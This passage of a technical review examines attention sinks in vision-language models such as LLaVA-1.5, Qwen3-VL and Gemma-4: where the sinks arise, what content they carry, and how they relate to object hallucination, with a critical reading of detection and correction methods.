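The average image had 2.6 encoder-born sinks. Language-model-born sinks appeared at layer 2, and each later layer had about seven. The other 567 or so tokens were ordinary. For both kinds of sink, the cutoff falls in a clear gap between the values for sinks and those for ordinary tokens. In the encoder, ordinary tokens have values below about 50 in dimension 650, and sinks have values above about 70.

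The two kinds look different when they enter the language model because of the projector. It has two small layers and no shortcut to carry the original vector through unchanged, so it spreads an extreme value in dimension 650 over many dimensions. An encoder-born sink therefore enters the language model with a large norm but no spike in any one dimension. A language-model-born sink gets its spike later, when a feed-forward block in an early layer writes it into dimensions 1415 and 2533.

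Fan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the language model creates this second kind of sink. They made the language model's sinks skip the second feed-forward block, changing nothing else. The sinks then became much less similar to the first token of the sequence, and the total attention to them fell markedly. The F1 score on POPE barely changed, from 85.9 to 85.7.

### Do the encoder's sinks attract attention?

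The two 2026 papers disagree about what happens after the projector to sinks that form in the vision encoder. Choi and colleagues found that these tokens still have longer vectors than ordinary tokens and receive more attention. Fan and colleagues write that the language model "largely disregards" them, and conclude that the language model's image sinks come from its own processing, not from the encoder.

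| | Fan and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-born sink | Vector length above 75 in CLIP's last layer | Value of at least 60 in dimension 650 of CLIP's second-to-last layer |
| Language-model sink | Score of at least 20, as defined by Kang and colleagues | Value of at least 20 in dimension 2533, excluding encoder-born sinks |
| Main model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Attention to encoder-born sinks | Low | Higher per token than for ordinary image tokens |

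Both papers find that the heavily attended tokens with massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533 acquire those activations inside the language model, at about layer 2. They disagree only about the few tokens that were already unusual when they left the encoder, and differences in method may explain some of that disagreement.

The two definitions of an encoder-born sink may select different tokens. Choi and colleagues apply their cutoff at CLIP's second-to-last layer, which is the layer LLaVA-1.5 passes to the projector, while Fan and colleagues use the last layer. A token whose vector becomes long only in the last layer would be a sink under Fan and colleagues' definition, even though its vector had an ordinary length in the layer LLaVA-1.5 uses.

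The definitions of a language-model sink also differ, although both use a cutoff of 20. Fan and colleagues divide the extreme value by the typical size of the token's entries, and Choi and colleagues do not. A token with a value of 30 in dimension 2533 counts as a sink under both definitions if its typical entry is 1. If its typical entry is 2, its score under Fan and colleagues' definition is 15, so only Choi and colleagues would count it. Sinks that form in the encoder enter the language model with long vectors and so have large typical entries, which makes them less likely to pass Fan and colleagues' test. This may explain some of the separation between the two kinds of sink.

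"Attention" can also mean either the share each token receives or the total a group receives. Choi and colleagues measured how much of its attention the last token of the prompt gives to each image token, averaged over heads. The average share is below 1% per token for every group. An encoder-born sink can therefore get several times as much attention as an ordinary patch, while all such sinks together, 2.6 on average, get less than 3%. A researcher looking at the total might reasonably say that the model mostly ignores them. Fan and colleagues do not give an attention figure alongside their claim, so it is hard to tell which sense they mean.

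On attention per token specifically, Choi and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured it in every layer. They repeated the measurement on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has a different encoder (SigLIP) and language model (Qwen2). Encoder-born sinks again received the most attention per token, followed by language-model-born sinks and then ordinary tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that removing the encoder's outliers from vision-language models improved the match between their text and the relevant parts of the image. This suggests that the language model gave those outliers more than a little attention, but removing them may also have altered the vectors of the other patches, which could explain the improvement.

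### The two kinds overlap

The two kinds of sink may be less distinct than their names suggest. Choi and colleagues define a language-model-born sink as a token that was ordinary in the encoder. This excludes every encoder-born sink from that group, even if the language model later gives it the same spike.

Some of their numbers are weak evidence that this happens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, between 9 and 10 image tokens per image pass the cutoff in dimension 2533 at the three layers they show the distribution for, but they report only about seven language-model-born sinks per layer. The difference is close to the 2.6 encoder-born sinks. If the larger count includes those sinks, most of them also become sinks of the language model's own type. The same reasoning doesn't work for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where about 20 tokens per image are encoder-born sinks but fewer than two pass the cutoff at layer 5.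 In one example image from that model, though, the spike appears by layer 4 in both kinds of sink.

In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the tokens that later become language-model-born sinks also stand out at the encoder's output, with raised values in dimensions that the definition of an encoder-born sink does not cover. The projector amplifies them, so they enter the language model with longer vectors than ordinary tokens but shorter ones than encoder-born sinks. Choi and colleagues did not see this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the future sinks had ordinary activations at the encoder's output.

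Even in LLaVA-1.5-7B, future sinks seem to be distinguishable before the language model's first layer. Fan and colleagues found that the vectors of language-model sinks were very similar across pictures when they entered the language model, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This does not contradict Choi and colleagues, because vectors of ordinary length can still point in the same unusual direction. But similarity across pictures is not enough to make a token a sink. Fan and colleagues also found a much larger group, about 30% of all image tokens, whose vectors are nearly the same in every picture (similarity above 0.98) but which receive little attention. They call these dead tokens.

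Plausibly, the encoder and projector give some image tokens a vector that happens to trigger the language model's early feed-forward blocks, which then write the massive activations that turn those tokens into sinks. Mao and colleagues found that a single channel controls this step in text-only models, which would be consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tested whether image tokens use the same channel.

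The choice of encoder could matter a great deal. Fan and colleagues found almost the same groups of repeated tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B as in the 7B model, but none in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, whose image tokens are more varied. Kang and colleagues found image tokens with massive activations in the slightly older Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, so a model without repeated tokens could still have image sinks. However, most of the detailed evidence on the origin of sinks comes from LLaVA-1.5 and its CLIP encoder.

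## Do image sinks carry content that the model uses?

An image sink might hold no information about the picture, information that later tokens don't use, or information that the answer depends on. When Kang and colleagues masked the image sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, its answers to yes/no questions barely changed. This result covers only one model and one kind of question.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. Its main test set was V*, which has 191 questions about small details in large images. Each question comes with a box marking the object it is about, and the box typically covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens.

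They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times as much attention from the question as the average image token. A V* picture has about 3,300 image tokens in Qwen3-VL, so a sink receives at least 3% of the question's attention to the image. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left most of the sinks in place.

In seven of the ten models, one to five such tokens per picture received between 24% and 81% of the image attention at the layer where sinks were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and InternVL3-8B, they received 12% or less. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first, which uses Qwen2.5 as its language model, and 24% in the second, which uses Qwen3. This suggests that whether image sinks form depends largely on the language model, although the two InternVL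 models may also differ in their training.

### A key that points the same way as the text sink's

The text sink attracts nearly every query because of its key. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if image sinks work by the same mechanism, their keys should point in the same direction. They measured this with a centred cosine similarity:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

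Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_t$ is the key of the text sink, and $\bar{k}$ is the mean key of all image tokens. The calculation runs separately in each head that has its own keys, and the results are averaged.

Subtracting the mean image key removes whatever all image keys have in common. Suppose two image tokens have keys (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the text sink has the key (10, 3). Their plain cosine similarities to the text sink are 0.98 and 0.92, so both look aligned with it. Subtracting the mean image key, (10, 0), changes the three keys to (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 3), and the similarities become 1 and −1.

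The researchers compared this measure with five others. The table shows how often each measure ranked a sink above an ordinary image token, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Feature used to find sinks | Mean over seven models (%) | Worst model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long internal vector | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar score from every question token | 78.4 | 65.0 |
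| Plain cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The older features fail mainly on Gemma-4. Its sinks have internal vectors less than twice as long as the median, so a token can apparently become a sink without a massive activation. Vector length is only a rough substitute for the score that Kang and colleagues used, so the table does not show how well that score would perform.

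Even the centred cosine identifies sinks less well on Gemma-4 than its 99% score suggests. A Gemma-4 picture has about 1,080 image tokens, so a sink can score 99% while about ten ordinary tokens rank above it. Among the top-ranked tokens, counting only as many as there were sinks, 95% to 100% were real sinks in the models outside the Gemma-4 family, compared with 61%, 18% and 7% in the three Gemma-4 models. A key aligned with the text sink's is therefore a good definition of an image sink in the other families, but in Gemma-4 many tokens with aligned keys attract little attention.

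### Removing and creating sinks

To test whether the alignment causes the attention, Zhang and colleagues edited keys in the four models that have image sinks and ordinary full attention: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They used 20 V* images and edited one layer per model. In the first three models, the sinks received between 36% and 75% of image attention before the edit. Removing the part of each image sink's key that points along the text sink's key cut that share to zero, while removing a random direction changed it by at most two percentage points.

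Pixtral needed a different edit because its ordinary image keys point away from the text sink's key. Zeroing a sink's component along that direction still left the sink distinct from those keys, and only halved its share, from 49% to 25%. Setting the component to the median for image keys brought the share to zero.

The researchers then created sinks by giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key. Their share of image attention rose from almost zero to between 91% and 97%. This was nearly guaranteed, because a token with the text sink's key gets much the same score as the text sink from every query, apart from any adjustment for position. The finding that natural sinks have keys like the text sink's is more informative.

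### Where the freed attention goes

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues edited keys at every layer. Any image token with a centred cosine above 0.5 had its key's component along the text sink's direction moved to the image median:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - \text{median}_m(k_m \cdot \hat{u})\big)\,\hat{u}$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key and the median runs over image tokens. If a sink's component is 8 and the median is 1, the edit subtracts 7. Queries and values stay the same, so the token keeps its content and loses only its pull. The edit skips any layer where more than 2% of the image tokens pass the cutoff.

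The first two columns of results show the effect of the edit on V*. The last two describe the sinks in the unedited models, at the layer where they are strongest.

| Model | Question's attention on the text sink, before → after (%) | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Sinks' share of image attention (%) | Size of sinks' contribution relative to the attention output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 | 70 | 11 |
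| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 | 75 | 13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 | 29 | 3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 | 77 | 16 |

The attention went back to the text sink rather than to the queried object, which is why the researchers call it "borrowed". Fan and colleagues saw the same thing when they deleted the image sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Much of this follows from how the softmax rescales the remaining weights. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the text sink, 20% to an image sink and 1% to the queried object. Removing the image sink divides every other share by 0.8, so the text sink rises to 75% and the object to 1.25%. The text sink gains most of the freed weight because its share was already the largest.

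Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, or about six of the 191 questions, and the next-token probabilities hardly changed. In InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the difference between the edited and unedited models also stayed small over reasoning texts of up to 192 tokens and did not grow along the text.

### Why the answers stay the same

The edit changes little because image sinks contribute little to the attention output. The last two columns of the table exaggerate this because they have different denominators. One gives the sinks' share of the attention to the image, while the other compares their contribution with the whole attention output, including the part from text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink alone takes 57% of the question's attention on average, so image sinks with 70% of the image attention have at most about 30% of the total. A contribution of 11% is still low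 for that weight, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 70% and 11%.

The value vectors are clearer evidence. In these four models, an image sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as the median image token's, and it points in a similar direction to the text sink's (cosine 0.7 to 0.8). Moving attention weight from an image sink to the text sink therefore replaces one small vector with a similar one. The edit shows that the model can do without the content of image sinks, but not that it could do without any sink, since the text sink still receives the weight.

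Zhang and colleagues also redirected the freed attention to the rest of the image, as Kang and colleagues proposed. Attention on the queried object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They dropped half or three quarters of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens from layer 20 onwards, either keeping or discarding the sinks, and accuracy was 73% every time. But if the model can lose three quarters of its image tokens at that depth without changing an answer, the test could hardly have detected harm from losing a few sinks.

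The edit did hurt one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-2B, even though its image sinks are weak. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on V* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench, another set of detailed questions about large images. The researchers traced this to layer 2, where the edit gave some ordinary tokens the median component and accidentally made them strong sinks. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought V* accuracy back to 65%, close to the 66% from a second run of the unedited model. The loss therefore seems to be a side effect of the edit rather than a sign that the model needed its sinks.

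### The exception: Gemma-4

In most layers of Gemma-4, a token can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. The image takes up about 1,080 tokens, so the question cannot attend to the text before the image, including the text sink. In these layers, a few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the image attention.

Zhang and colleagues shrank the image to 261 tokens, which brought the whole prompt within reach of the question's attention. The text before the image then received 37% to 49% of that attention, up from almost none, and attention to the strongest image token fell three- to fivefold. The image sinks seem to absorb attention that earlier text would otherwise receive. But shrinking the image also blurs it, so the shorter distance may not explain the whole change.

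Unlike the sinks in the other models, Gemma-4's have values of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers. Removing their contribution greatly changes the output's direction (its cosine with the original is 0.02 to 0.67, compared with at least 0.98 in the four models above). Later tokens therefore receive content from these sinks, though it is unclear what the content is.

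It is also unclear how much the answers depend on this content. The key edit barely worked on Gemma-4. In Gemma-4-E2B, for example, it lowered the strongest image token's share only from 41% to 39%. In Gemma-4-12B, the edit changed the next-token probabilities substantially on V* but hardly at all on the 4K version of HR-Bench, and the researchers have not found out why.

### Detailed questions are not hallucination tests

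All these accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, mostly about details in small regions of large images. None of the benchmarks in the study measures object hallucination. A model might answer such questions equally well with and without its image sinks but still write different captions, where the prompt does not specify which objects to name.

The edit clearly improves the attention map. In the four models in the table, the most-attended image token almost never lay on the queried object before the edit, and afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of pictures. When the model's next-word prediction was uncertain, Zhang and colleagues used the edited map to crop the region with the most attention and showed it to the model again. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop contained the object on 90% of the V* questions where the method was applied, compared with 22% with the unedited map. Across all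 ten models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average. The gain came from the close-up, and the model kept its sinks while generating the answer.

### Sinks from the encoder hold a summary of the scene

Most of the evidence that image sinks carry useful content concerns sinks that form in the vision encoder. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) selected image tokens whose vectors had a length of at least 100 in the encoder, and found three to five per picture in LLaVA-1.5-7B. While the model was answering, each of these tokens received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink that forms in the language model and 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

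Inside the language model, sinks that originate in the vision encoder have their largest values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Kang and colleagues used dimensions 1415 and 2533 to select the tokens for their masking test, so the test may have missed many of these sinks.

To see what the tokens contain, Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through LLaVA's language model in isolation and converted the results into words. The sinks mostly produced words related to cats for 300 pictures of cats, and words related to people for 300 pictures of people. Ordinary tokens produced far fewer relevant words.

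They also trained linear classifiers to predict properties of COCO pictures from the encoder's output. One classifier received the average of a picture's sinks, and the other received the average of five randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for two encoders.

| Property | Chance | CLIP, sinks | CLIP, ordinary | SigLIP, sinks | SigLIP, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
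| Category of the object | 10.0 | 86.5 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Brightness of the picture | 25.0 | 65.3 | 36.1 | 72.2 | 51.5 |
| Quadrant the object is in | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 34.5 | 28.0 |
| Number of objects | 25.0 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 59.9 | 49.5 |

Sinks hold much more information about what the picture shows than about where things are, which fits Darcet and colleagues' idea that such tokens store information about the whole image. The baseline is weak, however, because five random patches out of 576 may easily miss the object. An average over all ordinary tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

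### Does the language model use the summary?

Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether language models use the content of sinks. They gave the models either only the sinks that arise in the vision encoder or only the other image tokens. They drew 600 questions from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each picture was and how much each question concerned the whole scene. The models did well with sinks alone on questions with simple pictures, such as geometry diagrams. Removing the sinks improved answers to questions about details in complex pictures.

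This is evidence that sinks can help with some questions, but neither set-up includes a control run with no image, which would show how much the sinks added. The model may be able to partly answer a question such as "If the degree of 1 = 50.0, then what is the degree of 2?" from the text and a good guess.

The training-free method built on this finding gives small gains. It moves the sinks to the start of the image tokens, so every later image token can attend to them. On six models, it raised the average score on four general benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.42 points. It raised scores on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

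Their second method, DIYSink, trains one projector for the sinks and another for the ordinary tokens, then weights the two groups according to the question. It raised a 3.1-billion-parameter model's MME score from 1,455 to 1,682. The separate projectors alone raised it to 1,679, so weighting the groups added almost nothing in that test. LLaVA-7B, the closest of their models to those in the hallucination studies, gained only 5 to 10 points on MME from a baseline of 1,782.

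### A trade-off between whole scenes and details

Choi and colleagues studied both sinks that form in the vision encoder and sinks that form in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained classifiers on the model's internal vectors for CLEVR, a dataset of simple computer-generated scenes, to predict how many objects a scene contained, how large the largest one was, and which colours and shapes appeared. Classifiers using either kind of sink did better than those using five random ordinary tokens, especially in the early and middle layers, and the margin was widest for counting. The information persisted to the last layer.

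This is compatible with the finding that a sink's value is nearly empty, because a classifier reads the whole internal vector and can pick out a faint signal, while attention passes on only the value. Kang and colleagues found that image sinks in this model contributed less than ordinary image tokens. Sinks that form in the language model may therefore hold a description of the scene that later tokens hardly receive. Choi and colleagues caution that the presence of information does not mean the model uses it.

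They tested use by changing how strongly each group attracts attention. In one layer at a time, they multiplied the keys of the encoder-born sinks by a number between 0 and 1, and the keys of all other image tokens by 1 minus that number. They tried eleven settings per layer and recorded the best one for each type of question. On the MMStar benchmark:

- For questions about fine details, the best setting improved accuracy in every block of four layers, by 2.1 to 6.5 points.
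- For questions about the general content of a picture, even the best setting made accuracy worse, by 1.9 to 4.3 points.
- For logical reasoning, the best setting gained 7.1 points in layers 4 to 7 but lost slightly in most of the later layers.

Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks help the model with whole scenes but hinder it on details. The experiment supports this only weakly, because none of the eleven settings is the unmodified model. The middle setting halves the keys of all image tokens, so the experiment changes both the model's total attention to the image and how the model divides that attention. A drop in total attention could explain why every setting hurt performance on questions about general content.

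The gains also look larger than they should, because the researchers picked the best of eleven settings on the test questions. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 questions per type. The unmodified model got 24.7% of the detail questions right, about what guessing would get with four options, so luck could account for much of a gain of a few points.

### A gate that learns the balance

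Choi and colleagues trained a small network to set the balance between sinks that form in the encoder and other image tokens, so they didn't have to pick settings by hand. The network reads the last token of the prompt and sets the balance for the next layer. They trained it on 10,000 general examples and kept the rest of LLaVA-1.5-7B frozen. The table shows the change in accuracy on MMStar and on CVBench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations.

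| Version | MMStar (points) | CVBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model (accuracy) | 33.3 | 57.3 |
| Gate at layer 10 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Gate at layer 19 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gates at five layers | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 10 with as many parameters | +0.7 | −5.3 |

The gains are modest, and the layers were chosen using the same benchmarks that measured the gains. A gate at layer 2 lowered CVBench accuracy by 7.3 points.

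At layer 10, the network learned to multiply the keys of encoder-born sinks by only about 0.05 for counting questions, although the sinks had been most informative about counting in the classifier tests. It used 0.30 to 0.45 for the more general MMStar questions. So the model apparently answers counting questions better when it relies less on the tokens that best encode the count.

The type of sink seems to matter little for the gate. A version that separated sinks that form in the language model from all other image tokens gained 1.1 points on MMStar and 1.8 on CVBench, much like the original. The benefit may therefore come from adjusting image attention in general, not from a special role for sinks that form in the vision encoder. The dependence on task and layer also appeared in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but Choi and colleagues repeated only the hand-set test on that model, and the best gains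 were about two to three points.

### Inert tokens

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, identified heavily attended image tokens by the words they resemble. At every layer, they matched each image token's internal vector to the closest word in the model's vocabulary. An ordinary token covering a phone matched meaningless words in the early layers and "phone" after layer 20. Some background tokens matched the same unrelated word fragment, such as "kwiet", in most layers. The researchers call these inert tokens.

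They first listed such fixed words for each model, scoring a word higher if it dominated the tokens it appeared in, was common across tokens, and belonged to tokens that received a lot of attention. They then classed an image token as inert if words from the list filled a large enough share of its layers. They found inert tokens in LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Shikra, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL-7B.

Like image sinks, inert tokens attract attention persistently, lie mostly in the background and contribute little. Inert tokens are defined by the words they match rather than by massive activations or the direction of the key, but the same tokens may well meet all three criteria. A vector dominated by a few huge entries would match much the same word in every picture, whatever the patch shows. Chen and colleagues argue that their method identifies the troublesome tokens more precisely.

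They also found that, in the 300 heads that attend most to the image, inert tokens took a larger share of image attention when the model wrote a hallucinated object than when it wrote a real one. This does not show that the inert tokens caused the hallucinations, because the share could also change with position in the caption.

Knowing which tokens are inert helped the researchers choose which heads to strengthen. Their method, HAVAE, increases image attention in the heads that attend most to image tokens other than the inert ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it cut CHAIR_S from 48.2% to 18.2%, while the captions' F1 score, which also penalises missing objects, stayed about the same (76.4 and 76.7). When they chose heads by total image attention instead, CHAIR_S fell further, to 7.8%, but F1 dropped to 65.8, so the captions had probably become much less complete. Total image attention is a poor guide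 to which heads attend to the objects if some of it goes to inert tokens.

Chen and colleagues found no benefit from adding a penalty on attention to the inert tokens on top of HAVAE. Across four penalty strengths, CHAIR_S was 19.0% to 20.2%, against 18.2% without the penalty, and accuracy on POPE did not change. They read this as a notable loss of quality, but if the test used 500 captions, differences of one or two points are within the range expected from chance. The result still suggests that once a model attends more to the rest of the image, reducing attention to these tokens does little to reduce hallucination further.

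## Do hallucinated objects get less image attention than real ones?

According to the summary-token and image-sink explanations, a model invents objects because a full stop or a few useless patches draw attention away from the right part of the image. If either is right, the word for a hallucinated object should attend to the image less than the word for a real object, or attend to the wrong part of it.

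### Total attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* that hallucinated objects get less image attention than real ones. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images, and its captions contained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. For each word, they added up the attention it gave to all image tokens in layers 5 to 18, averaged over heads. This score, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR), was significantly higher for real objects, and a real object scored higher than a hallucinated one about 74% of the time.

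Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, compared later layers and found no such gap. In 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, object words attended strongly to the image in the first two layers, less in layers 3 to 19, most in layers 20 to 27, and less after that. In layers 20 to 27, real and hallucinated objects received about the same image attention. The paper's supplement repeats the comparison in layers 22 to 29 of LLaVA-1.5-13B, 19 to 29 of Shikra-7B and 15 to 28 of Qwen2-VL-7B. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference, and words that did not name objects attended to the image much less than either kind of object word.

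The two results come from different layers, so they do not directly contradict each other. Position in the caption may also explain the gap that Jiang and colleagues found, since Zohrabi and colleagues saw that gap vanish or reverse in the same layers when they compared objects at the same position. Wang and colleagues found no gap even without adjusting for position. If image attention also falls as the caption goes on in the layers they studied, hallucinated objects may get slightly more image attention than real objects at the same position.

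Zohrabi and colleagues found that the first mention of an object attends more to the image than later mentions do. Models usually mention a hallucinated object only once but often repeat a real one, so repeated mentions lower the average image attention for real objects. When they compared only first mentions at the same position, real and hallucinated objects attended to the image about equally.

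Attention in individual heads still seems to provide some information about whether an object is hallucinated. Zohrabi and colleagues' hallucination detector combines it with position and repetition. Removing the detailed attention features raised average CHAIR_S after correction from 19.4% to 22.0%, while removing position and repetition raised it to 36.1%.

In newer models, total image attention may be more informative. Chen and colleagues compared detection methods, including SVAR, with an object's position in the caption, counting only first mentions. The table shows how often each measure ranked a hallucinated object as more suspicious than a real one.

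| Model | SVAR (%) | Position in the caption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.2 | 72.2 |

In the three older models, SVAR does no better than position. According to Chen and colleagues, position accounts for about 93% of SVAR's response to deleted sentences in LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the three newer models, SVAR beats position by 4 to 5.4 points, so it must pick up something other than position. Hallucinated objects may actually get less image attention in these models, though the gap could be small.

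Hallucinated object words can also get more attention from the caption's earlier words without getting less from the image. *PAS* (2025), which introduced the Prelim Attention Score, reports that hallucinated object words attend more to the earlier caption than real ones do. An object word divides its attention among the first token of the sequence, the image, the user's instruction and the earlier caption. The extra attention to the caption can therefore come from the first token's share, which is usually large, and leave the image's share unchanged.

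All these comparisons use attention weights, and equal weights do not imply equal contributions. Suppose two object words each give 30% of their attention to the image. If one gives 5% to image sinks and the other gives 20%, the second receives much less information about the picture, because sinks pass on very little. Inert tokens are one example of such sinks, and they take a larger share of image attention when a model writes a hallucinated object. The image-sink explanation can therefore hold even if real and hallucinated objects get equal total image attention. The simpler explanation, that models attend less to the image when they hallucinate, is harder to defend for LLaVA-1.5.

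### What the attended image tokens show

Wang and colleagues examined which image tokens the object words attended to. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output layer to an internal vector to find the words that vector most resembles. When LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly wrote "suitcase", the most attended image tokens produced word pieces such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground, where the tokens produced no word for a phone. For a hallucinated handbag, the attended tokens produced "bottle", and for a hallucinated bicycle, "truck" or "motor".

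Image sinks could also explain this mismatch, but probably not in these examples. If no patch resembles the object, sinks might rank highest by default because they attract attention from every word. Sinks tend to produce unrelated words, though, whereas "bottle" and "truck" are at least plausible readings of a vague shape.

To find out whether the attended regions caused the errors, Wang and colleagues masked them in the image and had the model write the caption again. This gave two outcomes:

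- **Visual uncertainty:** The hallucinated object disappeared. It had apparently come from an ambiguous region, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl.
- **Contextual prior:** The object stayed, and the model's attention moved elsewhere. A model describing a kitchen might still mention a microwave because kitchens usually have one.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinations from visual uncertainty were about twice as common as those from contextual prior. In the contextual-prior cases, the attended tokens often produced the right word for what was there. For example, when the model hallucinated a microwave, it attended to a region that produced "vent". More attention to that region might not help, because the model seems to have the right information and still outputs the wrong word.

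The 2:1 ratio is only a rough guide, because rewriting a caption changes more than one object. In one example, masking the region linked to a hallucinated bicycle removed the bicycle from the caption, but it also removed a parked car that the original had mentioned. Some hallucinations might have disappeared after any change to the image. Masking random regions of the same size would show how many.

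Chen and colleagues drew a similar distinction by replacing the whole image with a blank grey one while keeping the caption. If the model still predicted the hallucinated object, they classed the error as language-based. Detectors that use internal signals outperformed those that use only output probabilities on language-based errors, but not on errors that depended on the image. The two methods may classify the same error differently, because a model might still predict an object when a few patches are masked but not when the whole image is replaced.

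### Detecting and correcting the two types

Wang and colleagues built a detector based on the mismatch. For each object word, it converts the three most attended image tokens into words and flags the object if they do not match it or a close synonym. On 500 images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR. This supports the claim that where a word's attention goes matters more than its total amount.

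For errors that disappear under masking, the corrected caption is simply the one written with the region masked. For the others, the method mixes two sets of logits:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\, z_t^{\text{vis}} + \alpha\, z_t^{\text{mask}}\big)$$

Here $z_t^{\text{vis}}$ comes from applying the output layer to the most attended image token, $z_t^{\text{mask}}$ is the model's usual output with the masked image, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $z_t^{\text{mask}}$. Suppose the logits for "microwave" and "vent" are 10 and 8 in $z_t^{\text{mask}}$, and 2 and 9 in $z_t^{\text{vis}}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, "microwave" gets 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 and "vent" gets 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.3, so "vent" now has the higher logit.

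Compared with greedy decoding, the method lowered CHAIR_S from 49.8% to 26.8% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 58.4% to 31.4% in Shikra, and from 31.4% to 24.0% in Qwen2-VL-7B. On the AMBER benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions covered 51.2% of the annotated objects with the method and 51.0% with greedy decoding, so the method did not work by making the model name fewer objects. PAI, which raises attention to the image, reached a CHAIR_S of 29.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 500 captions, this 3-point gap could be due to chance, so the correction results do not show which diagnosis is better.

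### Image tokens that mislead the model

Che, Liu and colleagues, in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, provide more direct evidence that a few image tokens can produce a hallucinated object. They first looked for layers where an object word attends to the right place. For 500 COCO images, they calculated the share of a word's image attention that fell inside the annotators' box around the object. In LLaVA-1.5, this share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25 and highest at layer 15. In most other layers, attention went to the same few tokens, as it would if they were image sinks, but this pattern was much weaker at layer 15.

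They then applied this to a picture of a fruit stand that LLaVA-1.5 described as having apples and oranges, although it had neither. They took the five most attended image tokens for each text token in the hallucinated words, 14 image tokens in total, and replaced them with zero vectors. The new caption had no apples or oranges and mentioned kiwis, which the first one had missed. Removing just three of the tokens, all from an area showing papayas, had the same effect. The logit lens decoded those three as "apple" and "orange".

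In this case, the model attended to the fruit but gave too much attention to tokens that represented it incorrectly. Increasing all image attention by half would also increase attention to the papaya tokens by half, so their share of image attention would not change. Unlike image sinks, hallucinatory tokens attract attention from a particular object word, and their content seems to affect the answer.

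Wang and colleagues' detector would probably accept "apple" in this example as a real object, because the attended image tokens do produce that word. A hallucinated word shows up as a mismatch only when the image tokens fail to support it. Che and colleagues note that the logit lens cannot find every hallucinatory token, so both supported and unsupported hallucinations exist.

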